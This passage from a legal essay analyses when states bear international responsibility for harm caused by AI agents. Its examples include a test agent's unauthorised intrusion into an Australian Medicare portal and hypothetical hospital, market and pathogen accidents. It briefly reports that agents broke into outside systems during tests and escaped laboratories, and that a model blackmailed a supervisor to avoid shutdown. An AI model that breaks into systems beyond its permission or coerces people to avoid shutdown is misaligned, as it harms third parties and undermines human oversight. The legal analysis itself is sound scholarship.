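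Nearly all of this debate concerns malicious activity. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published by Just Security and written by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says the duty "arguably" covers AI agents too, whether the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. It also concedes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and that agents may behave unpredictably.

Unpredictability is only a partial defence. The International Law Commission judged danger by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the operator had underestimated it. By that test, the break-ins that laboratories disclosed in 2026 made further ones foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which websites would be affected.

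### The alternative of sovereignty

A state could also avoid the argument over harm by claiming that an intrusion violated its sovereignty. Van Benthem, writing on EJIL: Talk!, takes two possible grounds for this claim from the *Tallinn Manual*. An operation may infringe a state's territorial integrity or interfere with inherently governmental functions, such as elections or tax collection. She notes that lawyers still disagree over whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break, but assumes that it is.

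Kurosaki divides governments into three groups. France and the African Union consider any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory unlawful, even if it does no damage. The *Tallinn Manual* and most Western states consider it unlawful only if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with government. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Kurosaki attributes much of this disagreement to espionage, since a strict rule would make routine intelligence work unlawful.

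He thinks custom is moving towards the strict view, and that AI gives the United States a reason to follow. Somebody who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can take a company's most valuable asset without disrupting its computers, so a rule that covers only damage may miss the theft. But if the United States adopted the strict rule to protect its laboratories, it would also strengthen other countries' complaints about AI agents that escaped from those laboratories. The interest in secret operations also remains strong, and the United States has given no sign of choosing.

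The sovereignty rule binds states, so it would apply directly only if a government body ran the agent or if the law treated a laboratory's conduct as the state's own. For a private laboratory, the injured state's sovereignty can still serve as the right that *Corfu Channel* requires, and the complaint would be that the laboratory's host state knowingly let its territory be used to violate that right.

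Whether an accident can violate sovereignty depends partly on whether the rule requires intent. Van Benthem raises this question with the example of a defensive AI system that a state deploys and that, without its operators' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She points out that the state might have had no wish to do harm and no reliable way to predict what the system would do.

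The general law of state responsibility does not require intent for every breach; each rule determines whether intent is needed. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Nobody had meant it to land there, but Canada claimed that the "mere fact of the trespass" violated its sovereignty. The two governments settled without a court ruling, so the claim shows only what Canada believed the law to be.

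International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) gives a further reason for not requiring intent. It argues that the law increasingly judges cyber operations by their effects and by what was reasonably foreseeable, and that AI strengthens this trend because it makes states of mind hard to establish. The argument is persuasive about where the law should go, but governments have not clearly endorsed this approach for violations of sovereignty. Britain's preferred rule, the ban on intervention, would be almost useless for accidents because it requires coercion, and an agent that accidentally enters a database is not forcing the government to do anything.

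### Four accidents against the threshold

The International Law Commission's definition of harm covers harm to people, property or the environment. To be significant, the harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or agriculture, and it must be objectively measurable. The *Tallinn Manual* sets a higher bar, "serious adverse consequences", although some of its experts preferred "significant" or "substantial" harm. The table applies these tests to four accidents. The last column is for the case where a state ran the AI system, to leave aside the question of private conduct.

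| Accident | ILC articles on prevention | *Tallinn Manual* duty | Violation of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare intrusion | No | No | Only if any unauthorised access is enough |
| Hospital outage after a break-in | Yes, if a physical link can run through software | Yes | Yes, on either view of the rule |
| Market crash from authorised trades | No | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Pathogen escape from a laboratory abroad | Yes | Probably outside the rule | Possible, but not as a cyber intrusion |

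The Medicare intrusion does not meet the threshold of serious harm because its known effects were so small. The time investigators spent on it can be measured, but it is hard to call that a serious loss to Australia. Under the strict view of sovereignty, Australia would only have to show that the agent entered without permission, whatever the effects. Under the effects-based view, it would have to show that the intrusion interfered with a government function. Reading a statistics server probably doesn't interfere with one, but altering the records that determine benefits probably would.

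But the duty to prevent harm depends on the risk an activity carries as well as the harm one accident causes. A harmless intrusion can therefore be evidence that a laboratory's tests carry a significant risk, even if it gives nobody a claim for significant damage. The International Law Commission accepted that the threshold for significant damage changes with what people value. If governments come to regard unauthorised copying of health data as a grave injury in itself, a future intrusion like the Medicare one might meet it.

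Suppose instead that an agent gets into a hospital's network, locks the staff out of patient records and delays emergency treatment. If patients die or suffer lasting injury, the harm is clearly significant and also meets the *Tallinn Manual* threshold. The loss of function would support a sovereignty claim. The only serious obstacle is the ILC's requirement of a physical link, and the argument from purpose is strongest here because the harm ends in physical injury. The sovereignty claim would be weaker if the hospital had installed the software itself and a faulty update had crashed its computers. The injury could be just as bad, but nobody would have entered the network without permission.

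The market crash could cost more than either of these and still not be covered by the law. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London mistakenly sold about $1.4 billion of European shares, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8 per cent. No AI was involved, but an AI trading agent could make a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its orders would reach the exchange through an authorised account, so there would be no intrusion, and the losses would pass from one investor to another without any physical step. Many prices might recover within minutes, which would make lasting damage hard to prove.

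Kreuzer regards economic harm as an emerging category of significant cyber harm, so a long crash that bankrupted firms might one day qualify. Just Security counts financial services among the inherently governmental functions, which would also help a claimant, but this view is very broad because private companies run most financial services. The claim would be much easier to make if the agent had broken into the exchange and disabled it, because the case would resemble the hospital outage.

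The pathogen case fits the old law best. In this case, an AI system that controls the ventilation in a high-security laboratory misreads a sensor and lets out a dangerous virus, which spreads across the border. Handling the virus is a physical activity, and the infections come from its physical properties, so the ILC's limit does not exclude the case. Even a very small chance of such an escape would count, because the harm could be disastrous. The country where the laboratory stands would owe the duty and could not avoid it by blaming the software.

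It would be harder to hold the country that developed the software to the same duty. Suppose a forgoing state runs the system in its own laboratory, on a model built abroad, and the virus escapes there. Only a defective product has crossed the border, and the forgoing state chose to install it. If a scientist acted on the system's advice, a human decision also came between the model and the release. The forgoing state could argue that the other government should have made the developer test the model for this use, but the ILC's articles and *Corfu Channel* would give that argument little support. Under present law, the forgoing state's best protection would be the terms on which it accepted the model.

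## When a private laboratory's accident becomes its state's responsibility

The duty to prevent harm binds governments, but a private company trained and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Australia could try to hold the United States responsible in two ways. It could argue that OpenAI's conduct counts as the conduct of the United States, which lawyers call *attribution*. Or it could accept that the conduct was OpenAI's own and argue that the American government failed to control a dangerous activity. Attribution fails for almost any private laboratory. A complaint about the government's failure is more likely to succeed, though the Medicare intrusion is a poor test case.

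### When a company acts for the state

Under the attribution rules in the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its organs, from parliament and the courts down to local officials (Crawford, *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*). This applies even if the organ was doing something commercial or the state's own law denies that it is an organ. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States under these rules. But the government of California, which regulates OpenAI, is one, because the acts of a federation's member states count as acts of the whole country. The United States could not excuse a careless Californian regulator by pointing to the division of powers in its constitution.

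A private company can also act for the state if the law gives it public powers, but only when it is using them. The ILC had in mind security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests somebody, but not when it sells a ticket. Training a language model is much closer to selling tickets. A licence would not change this, because permission to operate does not confer public authority. A state can therefore license its AI laboratories, as the ILC's articles on prevention require, without becoming responsible for everything they do.

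Under the International Law Commission's rule closest to the case of a laboratory with government ties, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. The ICJ set a demanding test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court refused to treat their abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. Ordinary government contracts create weaker ties than that. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but buying a company's services does not put officials in charge of its tests.

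Finally, a state can make private conduct its own after the event. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided that the hostages would stay. The court did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran. If the American government demanded files that a company's AI agent had taken from a foreign ministry, and then kept them for its own use, it might adopt the intrusion in the same way. Expressing regret or defending the company in public would not amount to adoption.

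### When the government runs the project

Just Security's claim that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state" is a fair summary for private laboratories but too broad for public ones. If a test agent run by Britain's AI Security Institute broke into a hospital abroad, Britain could not describe the test as someone else's conduct.

A state might argue that no human did anything wrong. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, takes this objection seriously, because the law attributes human acts and omissions to states, and the person supervising an autonomous system may have no real influence over it. She answers that somebody always decided to build, buy or switch on the system, and that the state's responsibility can rest on those decisions instead. She writes about armed forces, but her reasoning applies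 equally well to a government laboratory. She also considers treating a very advanced AI system as an agent of the state in its own right. That would solve the attribution problem, but she is wary of it because it lends support to the idea that machines have legal personality.

An official's disobedience does not excuse the state either. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible, even assuming their superiors had countermanded an order, because the men had used their position as officers. Likewise, a government researcher who ignored the containment rules would still be acting for the state.

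Attribution alone does not make an act unlawful, but it changes what the victim has to prove. A forgoing state must show that the government failed to take care if the laboratory is private, but if the government ran the agent itself, the forgoing state could invoke rules that forbid the act, such as the strict form of the rule on sovereignty. The government might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply. That plea fails if the government helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk, and it is hard to see how a government whose laboratory gave an agent internet access and few safeguards could avoid that exception.

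Some projects would fall in between. A contractor runs the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory for the American energy department, and a national AI project might use the same model. The government would probably have enough control for attribution if officials chose the tests and could stop them, but probably not if they only paid for the work and set broad goals. The ILC added that a state does not normally take on the risk that outsiders will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. A forgoing state would therefore want to know who approves each test as well as who pays for it.

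The two governments could avoid the problem of attribution by agreement. The rules on attribution apply only where a state has not given a specific undertaking or guarantee, so a state could promise to treat the conduct of its AI laboratories as its own. Few governments are likely to offer such a generous assurance against accidents.

### The state's own failure

Without such a promise, the injured state has to show that the government was at fault. After unknown killers murdered an Italian general, Enrico Tellini, and members of his party in 1923 while they were marking the border between Greece and Albania, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had "neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to catch the criminals. Boutin applies similar reasoning to AI companies and concludes that governments must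 regulate them where necessary. She argues that the companies being multinational is no excuse, since the duty covers those within a state's jurisdiction and requires only reasonable diligence.

A claimant would have to prove that the government knew or should have known of the danger, that it had some way to reduce the danger but did not use it, and that this failure led to the harm. The claimant may recover less than its whole loss, because the state pays only for its own omission. In the *Janes* case of 1925, Mexico had let the killer of an American mine manager escape. The claims commission awarded the manager's family $12,000 for Mexico's failure to pursue the killer, but did not hold Mexico responsible for the murder.

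Governments are likely to argue most about what a state knew or could have foreseen, because even an agent's developers cannot say exactly what it will do. In an article on causation for International Law Blog, Marques rejects this excuse for states that use AI in their own cyber operations. He argues that these states know they are releasing an unpredictable system into connected networks, so some unintended effects are foreseeable. His example is Stuxnet, malware that spread well beyond the particular industrial controls its makers reportedly targeted. He would excuse a state only for interference so sophisticated or unprecedented that nobody could reasonably have anticipated it.

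The argument is weaker against a government that has released nothing itself and only allowed a company to run tests. But a regulator needs to foresee only the kind of accident, not which website an agent will enter.

It is less clear how early a regulator should have foreseen break-ins by test agents. Before the summer of 2026, the evidence consisted mainly of warnings and laboratory experiments. Just Security had pointed out that agents able to write and run code could damage software in other countries, and cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid a shutdown. These gave governments good reason to ask questions, but were weaker evidence than a real break-in. The disclosures of 2026 made further intrusions by test agents clearly foreseeable, though a state could still argue that it could not have predicted a kind of harm that nobody had seen or seriously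 discussed.

Unpredictability can also count against the state. If nobody can tell what a model will do, that is a reason to keep it away from other people's systems until somebody can. Boutin takes this view of military AI, arguing that a state that cannot make a system comply with the law must stop developing it or put people back in control. A state that does neither, she argues, has not been diligent.

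### What governments already require

A tribunal would need a standard for judging what the government failed to do. The United States could not defend itself by saying that American law allowed the test, because a state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach of international law. Foreign laws do not bind the United States, but if several governments already require a precaution from their developers, it would be difficult for the United States to argue that the precaution is unknown or unaffordable.

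The European Union and California both require the largest developers to assess and manage severe risks. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later. Developers must test their models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lets each large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to publish and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

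These regimes also set reporting deadlines. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August. It sent its email about a month later, which is longer than any of these rules would allow. However, the reports go to domestic authorities, not foreign victims, and the intrusion was probably too minor to count as a critical safety incident in California.

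The laws are weakest on the testing of unreleased models, the activity that caused the accident. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the code of practice expects companies to begin assessing risks earlier. The Act also addresses systemic risks within the EU, which gives little assurance to a forgoing state elsewhere. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and leave out research that a company does not offer to the public. China's amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for AI risks to be monitored and assessed, but only in general terms.

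California's law comes closest to filling the gap. It requires developers' frameworks to cover a company's internal use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around human oversight. But the law targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent's break-in to one government website falls well below that threshold.

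The American federal government has relied on voluntary measures. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. A claimant could even cite the government's request for such controls as evidence that it knew about the danger. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If the United States cited California's law as proof of its diligence, a claimant could answer that the federal government had been trying to weaken such laws.

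Together, these rules support a standard that requires a government to make its largest laboratories assess severe risks and report serious incidents within days, and to penalise those that do not. They give much less support to a duty to contain every internal test. A tribunal could go further by following the *Alabama* arbitrators, who expected a government to change inadequate laws, but it would then rely on its own judgement of the danger.

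### The Medicare intrusion as a test of American diligence

Australia's claim is weak at the outset because the intrusion did so little damage. Australia would probably have to argue that the United States breached a duty not to let a private company violate Australian sovereignty from American territory. The American government does not accept that it has such a duty, but suppose that a tribunal did.

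The timing would then help the United States argue that it lacked knowledge. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, four weeks before Hugging Face announced its own break-in, and nothing so far suggests that American officials knew of the earlier takeover of the German wiki. OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the government's. Australia could reply that the government knew nothing because it had never required laboratories to report incidents. That reply has some merit, but OpenAI itself did not find the intrusion until August, so a duty to report would have produced no report in June.

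Australia has a stronger case on the measures available. In its notice to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password, and had created a small test file there. OpenAI could have blocked the agent from the open internet or monitored it as it worked. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, which was late morning in San Francisco, so OpenAI would not have needed a night shift to monitor the agent.

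The omission is also fairly easy to show. In June 2026 no federal agency licensed or inspected such tests, which falls short of the standard in the ICJ's climate opinion. The United States could point to its criminal law on hacking, the possibility of suing the company, and California's law. These answers have some merit, but the first two work mainly after the damage is done, and California's law is aimed at much larger accidents.

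The claim is most likely to fail on causation. Marques distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). Factual causation depends on which rule Australia says the United States should have had. If the rule had required only a written risk assessment, OpenAI might have written one and run the same test. A rule requiring live monitoring might have prevented the intrusion if somebody had reacted within the hour. A ban on internet access for models without safeguards would almost certainly have prevented it. But the stricter the rule, the harder it is to show that a reasonable government would have adopted it by June 2026, when no other government had clearly done so.

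The United States would also blame Australia. The portal was an old system with a serious flaw, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach. Under the ILC's articles, negligence by the injured state can reduce its compensation, but it does not cancel the other state's responsibility. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law either, and its government plans one only for 2027. This is awkward for Australia as a claimant, but it gives the United States a weak legal defence because the laboratory was not in Australia.

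Australia could therefore argue convincingly that the United States regulated too little, but it would struggle to prove that better regulation would have kept the agent out. A similar break-in in 2027 would give Australia a stronger case, because a tribunal could reasonably expect the American government to have dealt with tests of this kind by then. But if the second agent also only read a few files, Australia would still have very little damage to show.

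### When several states had a hand in the harm

In the Medicare case, one company in one country trained the model and ran the test. Many future accidents will be more complicated. Suppose an American company publishes a model's weights, a Brazilian firm builds an agent from them and runs it on rented servers in Ireland, and the agent disables a hospital in Kenya.

Kenya could bring claims against all three governments, though it could not recover more than its total loss. Each government would be responsible only for its own failure, but could still owe a large sum. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ ordered Albania to pay for all of the British loss it assessed, even though someone else may well have laid the mines.

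Kenya would usually have the strongest claim against Brazil, which had authority over the firm that chose the task and set the agent to work. Ireland is in a weaker position to prevent the accident, since a data centre's owner may not know what a customer's program is doing, and a government knows even less. Ireland's duty would matter most once somebody had warned it, because it could then have the servers switched off. If it did nothing, Kenya would have a claim much like Britain's against Albania.

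Nobody can recall published weights, so the American government's diligence depends entirely on what it required of the developer before release. Kenya could argue, borrowing from Marques, that users will foreseeably remove a model's safeguards and that Brazil's role does not break the chain of causation. This argument would be persuasive if the developer had published a model that it knew to be good at breaking into computers, but much less so if the Brazilian firm had added that skill by further training.

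The position changes if the American company keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers. The company can then monitor the Brazilian firm's agent and cut it off, and the American government can require it to do so for as long as the service runs. Closed models may carry other risks, but a government still has the means to stop an accident, and a forgoing state can blame that government for not using them.

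## Whether exposure to risk gives a state a claim before harm occurs

A forgoing state that fears a catastrophe needs a claim it can bring before one occurs. It might argue that the developing state is acting unlawfully by letting dangerous work continue, that it skipped a step it owed to others, such as a risk assessment, or that it owes compensation for the danger itself. These claims have very different chances of success. The forgoing state can win a ruling on a skipped step without proving any harm. It can hope to stop the work only if the precautions fall well short of the danger, and it has almost no chance of compensation for exposure alone.

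### Breach without damage

State responsibility does not in general require damage. Under the ILC's 2001 articles on the subject, whether damage is required depends on the obligation the state has breached. If a treaty requires a state to pass a law and it fails to do so, the other parties can complain even if the failure has not harmed them.

A duty to prevent harm is a harder case, because a state might argue that it has breached nothing until harm occurs. Pemmaraju recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the ILC's project on liability before Barbosa, proposed that a state should not face legal action merely for skipping a preventive step. Barbosa dropped that proposal after objections, but he would still have allowed redress only if the failure had led to harm. The 2001 articles on state responsibility also provide that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs.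 The ICJ relied on this rule in the Bosnian genocide case, holding that a state could breach its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide took place. By that reasoning, a government that let a laboratory take reckless risks would not have breached its duty to prevent harm if no harm resulted.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ took the opposite view for the environment, holding that a state's failure to act may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, argues that harm was never an element of the rule, because the rule exists to make states act before harm occurs. Risk triggers the duty, and the court measured risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. This agrees with the ILC's definition, which includes a low probability of disastrous harm.

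Brunnée's argument is persuasive, because a state that could complain only after an accident could never invoke the duty in time to prevent one. But the court was discussing climate change, which is already causing harm, so the judges did not have to apply the principle to a danger that might never cause any.

The available remedies depend on whether the claimant has suffered harm. A state that breaches an obligation must end the breach, make reparation and guarantee that it will not repeat the breach, according to *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a summary of the opinion by ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers. Brunnée adds that the duties to stop and not to repeat the breach apply even if nobody has been harmed, and that only compensation requires proof of harm.

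An exposed state might try to recover what it had spent on precautions, such as backup systems for its hospitals. As a partial precedent, it could cite the UN commission that, after the 1991 Gulf War, paid governments to investigate possible environmental damage, even though some studies might find none. However, the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable for losses from its invasion of Kuwait. Without a similar decision, the exposed state would have to rely on customary international law, and the *Trail Smelter* tribunal's refusal to award the costs of investigations makes success less likely.

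### A mill and a road

In the early 2000s Uruguay licensed two pulp mills, one of which was built, on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission and consult Argentina first. The International Court of Justice (2010) found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached these procedural duties. By eleven votes to three, it found no breach of Uruguay's substantive duties, which included preventing pollution. Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill, but the court refused and held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy for it.

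Critics thought this remedy was far too weak. In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard call the court's distinction between procedure and substance artificial and argue that it ruled out any stronger remedy. A dissenting opinion objected that Uruguay might have chosen a better site if it had consulted Argentina properly. Under the majority's approach, a government can build a factory without consulting its neighbour and still keep it.

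A forgoing state could not rely on the case for everything Argentina won, because the duty to notify and consult came from the treaty, as the American Society of International Law points out. The ICJ's 2015 ruling on a road in Costa Rica is more useful here because it rests on general international law, which applies without any special treaty. In 2010, Costa Rica began building the road along the San Juan, a river that belongs to Nicaragua, without assessing the road's effects on the river. The court found that this breached general international law and rejected Costa Rica's excuse that a border crisis had created an emergency. Studies carried out after construction began did not cure the breach.

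However, Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. The court estimated that the road had added at most about 2 per cent to the river's sediment. The court again declared the breach and ordered nothing further.

In both cases, Brunnée writes, the court seemed to think that a state could neglect its procedural duties without breaching the duty to prevent harm. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, still described this as the court's position two years before the climate opinion. In that opinion, the court treated assessment, notice and consultation as part of the care a state owes. A state that fails to do an assessment could therefore breach the duty to prevent harm, and a claimant could ask the court to order it to stop the work until it has done one. The court has not promised to grant such an order, and may still usually issue only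 a declaration.

Even a declaration can help the exposed state. Later in 2010, Argentina and Uruguay agreed to monitor the river jointly, which gave Argentina some of the information and influence it had lacked when Uruguay licensed the mills. A state that forgoes AI development might value similar access to a laboratory's tests more than a small payment.

### Orders before judgment

Because a case can take years, an exposed state would probably ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect its rights until the judges decide. The ICJ first considers whether it appears to have jurisdiction, whether the claimed rights are at least plausible and whether the measures would protect them. It must also find a real and imminent risk that irreparable harm will occur before the final judgment. Requests based on exposure tend to fail this last condition. The court refused to halt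 construction of the Uruguayan mills in 2006, and in 2013 it refused Nicaragua's request for measures against the road.

The *MOX Plant* case shows that a state exposed to risk may win an order for cooperation even when a tribunal refuses to halt the risky activity. Britain had built a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening it. The tribunal saw no urgent need to do so in the short time before a separate arbitration panel could take over the dispute. But it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and devise ways of dealing with them, because "prudence and caution" required it. The dispute ended years later without a ruling on the plant's safety, after the EU's court held that Ireland should have used EU procedures.

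The same tribunal had gone further in 1999, when Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and the judges said they could not settle the matter. They still restricted the fishing, because both sides agreed that the stock was already severely depleted. States exposed to risks from AI have no comparable agreed fact to support a claim.

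An AI catastrophe would clearly be irreparable, so the parties would argue about whether it was imminent. A forgoing state would have the best chance if it objected to one planned event, such as a test of a model known to be good at breaking into computers that would have internet access. It would have little chance of suspending a whole industry. Even for a single test, it would need details that the laboratory keeps secret, so it might first have to obtain an order requiring that information to be shared.

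### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to show that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI might wipe out humanity. Nobody can give a reliable figure for the chance, but nobody can rule it out.
2. International law contains a general *precautionary principle*. Where a threat is serious or irreversible, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay.
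3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from grave threats, including those that private companies create, even if the threats are uncertain and distant.
5. This duty also protects people in other countries whom activities on the state's territory endanger.

Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the danger and regulate AI developers. They cite human rights cases that call for laws on licensing, safety and supervision of dangerous activities, but leave the precise form of AI regulation open.

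As evidence of the danger, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of language-technology researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also mention a forecast of less than a 1 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043. Their argument requires only a credible possibility of catastrophe, so neither figure has to be right. This premise is easy to defend, but it leaves open how much a state must do about the risk.

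The premise about precaution is more doubtful. Governments have written the precautionary principle into many environmental treaties, and Druzin and colleagues also find it in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They acknowledge that there is legal authority against the premise. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it did not apply generally outside environmental matters.

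The ICJ's climate opinion has weakened some of these objections. According to Brunnée, the court accepted that precaution is an integral part of the care states owe to the environment. It did not extend this to technology in general. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle has always served to protect human life, as the Rio and Stockholm declarations show. This is a fair reason for courts to extend the principle to AI, but weak evidence that they already have.

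Whether the precautionary principle obliges states to act depends on how one reads it. James Crawford, a leading authority on state responsibility, thought one could read it as a justification for regulating uncertain dangers. A state that restricts foreign AI products could then cite the principle in its defense against a trade complaint, but could not use it to force another state to regulate. Druzin and colleagues prefer a stronger reading, which treats precaution as part of due diligence. They rely on a 2011 opinion by the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, the origin of the ICJ's rule against ignoring plausible signs of danger. That opinion gives good support for a duty to investigate, but weaker support for a duty to prohibit.

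The human rights premise has similar limits. Druzin and colleagues cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 the committee adopted a commentary on the right to life that requires states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no death follows. It has also considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, in a complaint against Australia by islanders who feared rising seas. The committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

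The European cases are also of limited help, because they do not show how a court would treat a danger that experts dispute. Druzin and colleagues cite them to show that the duty covers potential threats, such as a waste dump or a reservoir near people's homes, but both dangers had materialised before the cases reached court. The dump in Istanbul had exploded and killed 39 people after an expert report warned the authorities about it. The cases therefore show only that a state must regulate a known danger before it kills. When residents near a Swiss nuclear power station complained about its licence, the court ruled against them in 1997 because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger.

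For a forgoing state, the most important premise is that the duty protects foreigners. The Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accept this for harm that starts on a state's territory. The European Court of Human Rights does not go so far, and held in 2024 that Portuguese applicants could not sue 32 other states over the effects of those states' emissions. The United States has long denied that its duties under the covenant apply abroad and has never joined the American convention. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds every state. The customary ban on arbitrary killing is well established, but a customary duty to protect foreigners abroad from private companies is much less so.

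An accident that caused human extinction would also kill the developing state's own people. That state must protect them regardless of what it owes foreigners, and the precautions needed would largely protect foreigners too. Parties to the covenant have a legal interest in one another's compliance, so a state that forgoes development could complain that the United States was endangering Americans. This argument would be unusual but legally defensible. It would not cover smaller accidents that threatened only people abroad.

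### When experts disagree

Some critics oppose early regulation without dismissing the danger. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, an American law professor, who argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is disputed, so regulators should wait until they know more. They also quote Castro and McLaughlin, who warn that precaution would slow growth and social progress. Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. For instance, if AI could speed up medical research, stopping it might also lead to deaths.

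In reply, Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein himself supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They also distinguish weighing costs against benefits from choosing the cheapest measure that achieves the goal. The Rio Declaration calls for the second when it refers to "cost-effective measures". Another weakness of waiting is that regulators who cannot inspect the laboratories will learn little in the meantime. This supports early inspection and testing, which cost far less than a ban.

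Expert disagreement about the chance of an accident greatly affects how strict preventive measures must be. Suppose some experts put the yearly chance of an accident that kills 80 million people at one in ten thousand, and others put it at one in a million. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year on the first estimate and 80 on the second. The International Court of Justice provides no formula for choosing between such estimates or for turning an expected toll into a standard of care.

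The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) is a resolution by a private body of leading international lawyers. It requires an assessment whenever there are "plausible indications" that a planned activity may cause harm. If the activity may carry a risk of serious or irreversible harm, the state must also take appropriate precautions. The resolution is not binding and covers only the environment outside national territory, but a court could apply the same sequence to AI. Expert disagreement would then be a reason to investigate, and the findings would determine how extensive the precautions had to be.

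Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that a model is safe before they sell it, because developers hold the relevant information. Judge Weeramantry made a similar argument about France in a 1995 dissent on its nuclear tests. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ rejected it in the *Pulp Mills* case. A court could still draw conclusions from a laboratory's refusal to share its records, which would partly address the developers' information advantage.

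### Who may complain

Under the ILC's articles on state responsibility, a state counts as injured if another state breaks a duty owed to it individually, or breaks a duty owed to many states in a way that specially affects it. The ILC's example is pollution of the high seas that fouls one country's beaches. When the duty is owed to the international community as a whole, any other state may demand that the breach stop, and may seek reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

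In 2023 Brunnée and Schrijver left open who could enforce the duty to protect areas outside national territory. In 2025 the ICJ and the Institute of International Law both answered that any state could. Brunnée was one of the two rapporteurs for the Institute's resolution, so her article and the resolution are not two independent sources of support for a wide reading.

The United Nations General Assembly asked the court specifically about states, particularly small islands, that are injured or specially affected by climate change. The court replied that these states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states. A forgoing state might argue that AI specially affects it because it bears the danger without building the technology. This is a good political argument but a weak legal one, because the test concerns how the breach affects the state. A country whose hospitals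 all run on software that a new model can break into has a better legal argument.

A risk of human extinction threatens every state and may not affect any one state specially. In that case, a state that forgoes frontier AI would have to base its claim on a duty owed to all states or on a treaty. The ILC considers every party to a disarmament treaty injured by a breach, because each party's restraint depends on that of the others. An agreement under which some states forgo frontier AI could work the same way if it made their restraint conditional on precautions by the states that develop it.

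### Three dangers without victims

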